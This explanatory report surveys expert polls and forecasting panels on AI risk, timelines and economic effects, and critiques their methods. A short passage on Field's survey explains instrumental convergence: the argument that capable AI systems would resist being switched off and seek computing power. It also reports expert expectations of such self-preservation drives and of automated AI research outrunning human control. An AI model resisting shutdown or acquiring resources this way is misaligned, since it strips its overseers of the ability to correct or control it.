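Some critics object to asking for such numbers at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing the question in terms of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for such numbers treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The objection about hidden uncertainty is only partly fair to Grace and colleagues, who reported a good deal of uncertainty. In their survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these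 optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

### Similar questions put to other experts

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked, as a February 2026 poll shows. The organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent, five times the median for a similarly worded question in the 2023 survey. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and respondents gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033.

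The attendees may have thought about these questions more carefully than most AI researchers, but they also decided that the danger was serious enough to work on. People who study the same arguments and find them weak usually move on to other work and aren't invited, so the poll can't show whether studying the risk makes people think it is larger.

Attendees' comments also show that people can give the same probability while having different events in mind. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

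Other experts have been asked about disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert could therefore expect several AI catastrophes by 2030 and still consider extinction almost impossible.

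### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) wanted to know what AI researchers care about and how this compares with what the public cares about, so most of their questions did not ask for predictions. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

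The paper analyses 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. It reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the number who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from about 4 per cent of the people emailed. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English. The paper dates from March 2026, but respondents gave their opinions in 2024. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out when the first results appeared that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

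The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, less than hype (5.1 per cent).

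The size of each category depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. It counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, meaning the problem of getting AI to follow human values and instructions, and had further categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Together these five make up at most 12 per cent of the answers, about the same as malicious use. But some of those answers have nothing to do with catastrophe, and other worries would also grow if their categories were combined. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. These worries about how people will use AI formed the largest cluster the team described.

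Researchers' expectations about AI were related to their current worries. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the team did not define the term. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and much less likely to worry about hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

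### Researchers and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. They compared their results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public that had used some of the same questions.

Researchers and the public differed widely on AI's benefits. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought that the benefits outweighed the risks or were about equal to them, compared with 57 per cent of the public. More than a third of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three concerns from a list of harms. The public's fourth concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was that people would spend less time with one another.

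The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later. The team found no substantial differences between researchers working in Britain and the rest. A shared list of harms also doesn't mean the two groups would accept the same risks. A researcher who expects AI to transform medicine may put up with more fraud than someone who expects no benefit from AI.

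This is still evidence against a simple deficit model. If public concern came mainly from ignorance of the technology, we would expect people who understand it to have different concerns. The public and the researchers disagree mostly about whether AI will do any good, and facts about how the technology works may do little to settle that. The answer depends partly on who will benefit, and a large majority of the researchers themselves worried that some people would benefit more than others.

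Asking only whether benefits outweigh risks also hides the researchers who expect both to be large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which about 41 per cent saw both as high, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Someone who sees both as high might tell the UCL team that benefits and risks are balanced, and so might someone who expects little of either.

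### How 5 per cent and 3 per cent can both be true

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's account of its survey, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The same group of people could have produced both this result and the AI Impacts result, although the two appear to contradict each other.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 45 put the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1 per cent, ten put it at 5 per cent, and 45 put it at 10 per cent or more. The median is 5 per cent. Three of the same 100 researchers write "extinction" when asked for their single biggest worry about AI.

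Elena is one of the 45 who said 10 per cent or more, but not one of the three. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next century. She is also nearly certain that forged videos will affect the next election in her country, so she writes "misinformation". Both answers are sincere, because she was asked first how likely an event was and then to choose one worry out of many. A researcher can give extinction a substantial probability without ranking it first.

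The UCL survey therefore does not show that 97 per cent of researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, nor does the AI Impacts survey show that half of them think about it much. The AI Impacts respondents were also concerned about nearer problems, and more than half thought that AI making misinformation worse deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Someone who works on existential risk might say that Elena has her priorities wrong, because a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is far worse than a near certainty of a distorted election. Elena could reply that she has little confidence in her 10 per cent, which she gave because the form required a number, and that she can do something about forged videos but has no idea what to do about extinction. The real dispute between the two teams is over her first point. RAI UK says that researchers' answers are valuable because they show how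 researchers see risks today, not because they predict what will happen. If that is right, we can learn about researchers' attitudes from the 5 per cent median, but very little about the danger.

### Tools or agents

Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, surveyed experts to find out why their estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 responded (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most respondents were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about it.

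The answers tended to form two clusters. In one, respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the other, respondents saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The correlations behind these clusters were fairly weak, so the clusters describe tendencies more than two separate groups of people.

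Field found that 77 per cent of respondents (78 per cent in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think the risks are overstated and still think researchers should be concerned about them.

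Field also tested whether respondents knew concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system that schedules trains and one that designs drugs both fail at their tasks if someone switches them off, and both can usually perform better with more computing power. If they plan well enough, each has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computing power, even though nobody gave it either goal. This is one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to try to preserve itself.

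In Field's detailed results, 21 per cent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract instead gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

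This applies a deficit model to experts, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, but only a fifth knew the term for the argument.

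Field also ran a small experiment to test more directly whether information changes minds. Respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one from Joy's 2000 essay, and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse, included for comparison. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show that opinions were entrenched, because a few minutes' reading is a weak test and some respondents had probably met the arguments before.

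### Company and university researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) later interviewed 25 researchers about a more specific possibility, that AI will take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

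Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and they found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the figure doesn't show what share of AI researchers hold this view. Eighteen said that automated research would make other AI risks worse by speeding everything up. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. Twenty had a clear view on whether companies would release AI systems that can automate research, and half of those expected companies to keep the systems for their own use, where outsiders would know less about them.

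Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. Academics more often expected obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Company researchers said they had watched successive arguments for a slowdown turn out to be false. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants noted that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

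These interviews are relevant to a hypothesis that O'Donovan and colleagues take from the sociology of science, that "distance lends enchantment". People who work directly on a technology see the failed experiments and doubtful judgements, so they should be less certain about what it will do than people one step away, who see mostly the finished results. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports this hypothesis.

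The paper gives little evidence that researchers closer to the technology are less certain about it. It shows that researchers have more varied concerns than the public debate suggests, but people can disagree widely while each is completely certain, and the paper doesn't compare the certainty of researchers closer to and further from the technology. In Field and colleagues' interviews, the people closest to the most advanced systems were the ones who thought the path was clear. That isn't decisive either, because several participants noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so they may have been certain before they worked on those systems. Asking researchers how certain they are before they join a company and again two years later would help test this.

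The gap between the groups may have narrowed since 2025. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes a meeting of academics and safety researchers in October 2026. The academics had long avoided speculation because earlier generations had overpromised and damaged the field's reputation. They were still somewhat more cautious than the safety researchers, but so many capabilities already existed that they no longer needed to speculate much. The paper reports that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were sure AI would not do soon.

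### Support for slowing down

In the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent agreed, according to Tech Brew. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

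Opinion may have changed over the two years, but these results alone don't establish that it did. Someone who thinks the present pace is about right would disagree with "as quickly as possible" and also reject a slowdown. In Field's earlier survey, when respondents chose from four options, 49 per cent already wanted AGI either "eventually, but not soon" or never. Showing a trend requires asking comparable people the same question each time, as LEAP, a standing panel of forecasters, tries to do.

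In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees signed a public request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that does AI research.

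The signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a slowdown now. This wording allowed people with quite different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that companies must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination may be needed, and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

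The signatories selected themselves, so they are not a random sample of AI company employees. A poll of a thousand randomly chosen employees would show how many agree, disagree or don't know, but a statement records only those who agree and are willing to say so. Readers can't tell whether an employee who didn't sign opposed the request, feared for their job, disliked one sentence or never saw the statement. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the employees who read the statement signed it, which could be nearly all or only one in twenty.

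Signing is also public, so colleagues and managers can see who has signed. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees might find it easier to sign, or harder to refuse, after their boss has signed. By September *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories, but a list like this normally grows as more people hear of it, even if nobody changes their mind.

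The statement is better evidence about the people who did sign. Many of them build these systems, and some run the companies that would have to slow down. They put their names to a warning that their own work might get out of control, which an anonymous survey respondent does not have to do. To learn how many of their colleagues agree, someone would have to poll all the staff anonymously and let them say no.

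## Forecasting panels and the dispute over how fast society will change

Surveys show what researchers think, but not whose predictions deserve trust, because nobody can check an estimate such as a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. Forecasting panels try to solve this problem by also asking about events that will happen, or fail to happen, soon enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, has run two large panels that cover AI, and some of their questions now have answers. The forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but it is much less clear whether they have also underestimated how fast society will change.

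### Questions that events can settle

A panel's question needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer, and "Will AI transform mathematics?" lacks both. A panel could instead ask whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven published Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Once the answer is known, forecasters call the question "resolved" and can score everyone who answered it.

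A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60 per cent can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so, but 0.33 by saying 90 per cent to sound decisive.

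Panels usually also collect written reasons and put the same questions to comparison groups, normally including superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished a year of a US government forecasting tournament in the top 2 per cent, or did very well on a public forecasting site. Most of the questions they were judged on were about geopolitics over short periods, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

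Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't motivate accuracy on a question about 2100, because the forecasters won't live to see their scores. Organisers sometimes ask participants to predict each other's answers instead, because they can score those predictions immediately. But this rewards participants for knowing the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

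Between June and October 2022, FRI brought together 169 people, some experts on threats to humanity and the rest superforecasters. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams, and exchanged arguments in writing. FRI paid bonuses to people who persuaded others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median for extinction was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38.

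Four months of discussion hardly changed this disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the result puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because two such groups should move closer together when they share evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

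This looks like the kind of entrenchment relevant to Berg's warning. Both sides kept their views despite hearing opposing arguments and having money at stake. But they may have done so because the discussion was poor. Participants later complained about slow comment threads, feedback that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said they had changed their mind in many conversations, but never in that format. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

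The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement long concerned with extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Part of the gap may therefore reflect who agreed to spend four months debating extinction.

A separate survey of the public gives reason to distrust very small probabilities from anyone. When FRI asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their answers might change less with the question's format, but FRI did not run the same comparison on them.

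### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI, and in each case AI did better than most forecasters expected. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

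| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the results are less independent than they look. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that trend would have gotten all four wrong.

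Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters made up for their weaker AI forecasts on other topics, especially green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Assuming that technology moves more slowly than its specialists hope would have helped a forecaster on hydrogen but led to worse forecasts on AI.

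On average, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts of risk to trust. But the participants who were most accurate on short-run questions gave roughly the same estimates of extinction risk as the least accurate ones, so the tournament so far offers no reason to prefer either the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent.

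### LEAP and the Technological Richter Scale

FRI's second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers. The experts answer a new survey about once a month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. In the early rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

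In the first forecasts, experts expected large changes at a moderate pace. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. The median forecast for the share of adults turning to AI for companionship every day was 15 per cent, up from 6 per cent. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same answers. This is surprising because, in interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers saw a clear path to automated research, while academics expected obstacles. The disagreement in LEAP was mostly within professions, and many individuals were also very unsure of their own forecasts.

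One question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by how much they affect society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasters divided 100 per cent probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

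| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' shift was 0.20, the amount a forecaster's mean rises when they move a fifth of their probability from "credit cards" to "electricity". But among the experts and superforecasters, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one level.

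The superforecasters moved most, halving their distance from the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups argued for four months without coming closer together. Nine months of watching AI improve seems to have had more effect, although the comparison is loose because the tournament dispute was about extinction and this one is about AI's importance. The public barely moved, so the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. If this continues, scientists who want to discuss AI with the public will find their views further from the public's each year.

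A high level on the scale means that AI has a large effect, whether good or bad. FRI asked separately about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Some 58 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Nearly three quarters of experts also believed AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with just under half of the public.

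About two thirds of both experts and the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters. No event will settle whether this has happened, so these answers are opinions and belong with the survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later round, in which panellists thought that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy but did not expect happiness to keep up.

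LEAP's 2050 forecast for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that this happens by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

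### A misreported result

When FRI released LEAP's first results in November 2025, it stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The figure was striking because the leaders of AI companies were predicting something similar within a few years. But FRI had asked what share of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of the progress made by then, rather than how probable each scenario was.

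Ruth and Daniel, who disagreed about bookkeepers, could both answer 23 per cent and mean different things. Daniel is sure that progress will be moderate and gives the rapid scenario no chance, but he expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". Ruth thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of an explosion in capabilities so obvious that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.

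Readers, including a blogger called titotal, pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version reports that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid". This is a weaker statement, and it can't be turned back into a probability. The mistake arose because the survey asked people to predict other people's answers, which makes vague questions scoreable but changes what the answers mean.

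A further problem was that none of the scenarios described AI stalling completely. Even in the "slow" one, the closest option for someone who expected a stall, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

### Two LEAP forecasts against events

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a human expert. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

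That was already past the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that the range of tasks AI can complete unaided doubles every four to seven months. Even if the METR record doubled only every seven months, it would pass 6 hours by the end of 2026 and reach 8 hours in early 2027. The median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2037.

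A few months earlier, in late 2025, the panel's median expert had predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost immediately. The miss was smaller than it sounds. A commenter noted that the set had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them.

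In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 per cent, and another quarter less than 30 per cent. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method, which OpenAI denies, but his own work also relied heavily on AI, so what the experts were asked to forecast had happened on either account. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

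The median expert gave the event a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040, which earned a fairly good Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A forecast of 81 per cent would have scored 0.04, one of 50 per cent 0.25, and one of 30 per cent 0.49. But this score ignores timing. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60 per cent chance is about 4 per cent in any one year, and the event happened within about a year of the forecast. The median expert was right to think it more likely than not, but probably expected it far too late.

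All these misses are in the same direction, and all concern tasks with checkable answers, such as a proof or a working program. Predictions about how people and organisations will use AI have been more accurate. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's website, compares American businesses' expected use of AI between 2023 and 2026 with their actual use. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

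### Automated research or slow institutions

Even if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, forecasters would still have to judge how that would affect hospitals, schools and accountants. The best-known answers come from two publications from April 2025.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells the story of an American company that automates programming in early 2027 and then sets huge numbers of copies of its AI to work on AI research. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and by the end of the year the company has an AI that is far better than people at every intellectual task. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues delayed their forecast date for the full automation of programming by about three years, and in 2026 they reversed part of that delay as models improved.

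Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. A new method first has to become a reliable product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work, contracts and rules around it. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs as soon as it becomes good at it, because someone first has to test it, insure it and decide who is to blame for mistakes. On this view, even a sudden jump in capability would reach most of society slowly. Narayanan also co-authored LEAP.

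Those who expect rapid change have a good reply to part of this. The loop in *AI 2027* runs inside one company, so it doesn't depend on hospitals or accountants changing anything. By the time institutions start to adapt, AI may be much more capable than the systems they were adapting to. But AI research still needs experiments, which take time and a great deal of computing power, and even a clever researcher may have to wait for computers.

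In November 2025 the two groups wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AI would no longer be normal once it was widely used. So their dispute is largely about whether and when that will happen.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but did not assume that superintelligence would follow. They still held that the pace of AI's effects on society would depend mostly on human and organisational change. They also pointed to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, LEAP's forecasting errors on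 mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how far AI will exceed forecasts in management, teaching or law.

### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where the disagreement lies. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. Participants forecast the American economy first without a set assumption about AI progress, and then assuming that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. This let the researchers separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about what AI would do to the economy.

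Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2 per cent a year unless AI progress is rapid, and 6 per cent if it is. One thinks rapid progress is 40 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 3.6 per cent (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2) and 2.4 per cent, and the whole difference comes from how likely they think rapid progress is. Now suppose both think rapid progress is 25 per cent likely, but one expects it to bring 8 per cent growth and the other 3 per cent. Their forecasts are 3.5 and 2.25 per cent. The gap is about as large, but they agree about AI progress and differ only on how much it would raise growth.

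Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly of this second kind. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 per cent, yet the median growth forecast was only 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above official projections. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure.

The economists forecast modest changes, none of them unprecedented, even in the rapid scenario, where AI does research in days that used to take years and outperforms every freelance programmer. They forecast growth of 3.5 per cent and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Experts across the study attributed about half of that fall to AI, which amounts to some 10 million jobs.

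Critics can reasonably ask whether the economists took the scenario seriously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites published estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The highest estimates assume a feedback loop in which AI produces both goods and new ideas, and the extra output pays for more AI. The lowest assume that most of the tasks AI can do are worth little or that AI does them unreliably. A middle position holds that growth depends on whatever AI can't yet do. For example, if an AI designs a building in a minute but the planning office takes a year to approve it, the building still takes more than a year.

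Economists and the public also want different remedies. About 72 per cent of the economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent a guaranteed job for everyone. The public supported all three. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because people can agree on how many jobs AI will eliminate and still disagree about what the government owes the workers who lose them.

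### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Another comparison appears to place the disagreement elsewhere. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work.

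In both groups, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the increase was about the same size in each group. Staff and the public therefore seem to differ about what AI will be able to do, while Karger and colleagues' experts differed mainly about the effects those capabilities would have.

Both findings can be right, since one compares two very different groups and the other compares experts with fairly similar views of AI. Anthropic's staff build the technology, use it constantly and do a lot of programming, one of the things it does best. Among the staff, 59 per cent said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of Americans who use AI at work. The staff's experience may help them foresee how other jobs will change, or it may lead them to generalise from an unusual job.

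The researchers then fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median staff member's answers imply that the American economy will be growing by 17.1 per cent a year in 2030, compared with 5.4 per cent for the median adult's. At the higher rate, the economy would double in under five years.

The public's figure is more puzzling, because the median answer was only 2.5 per cent when Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly. People may not work out what their expectations of AI imply for growth, or the model may overstate how much growth AI capability produces. The model also applies the same link between AI and growth to everyone's answers, so its growth figures can't show disagreement about that link, the issue that divided Karger and colleagues' experts.

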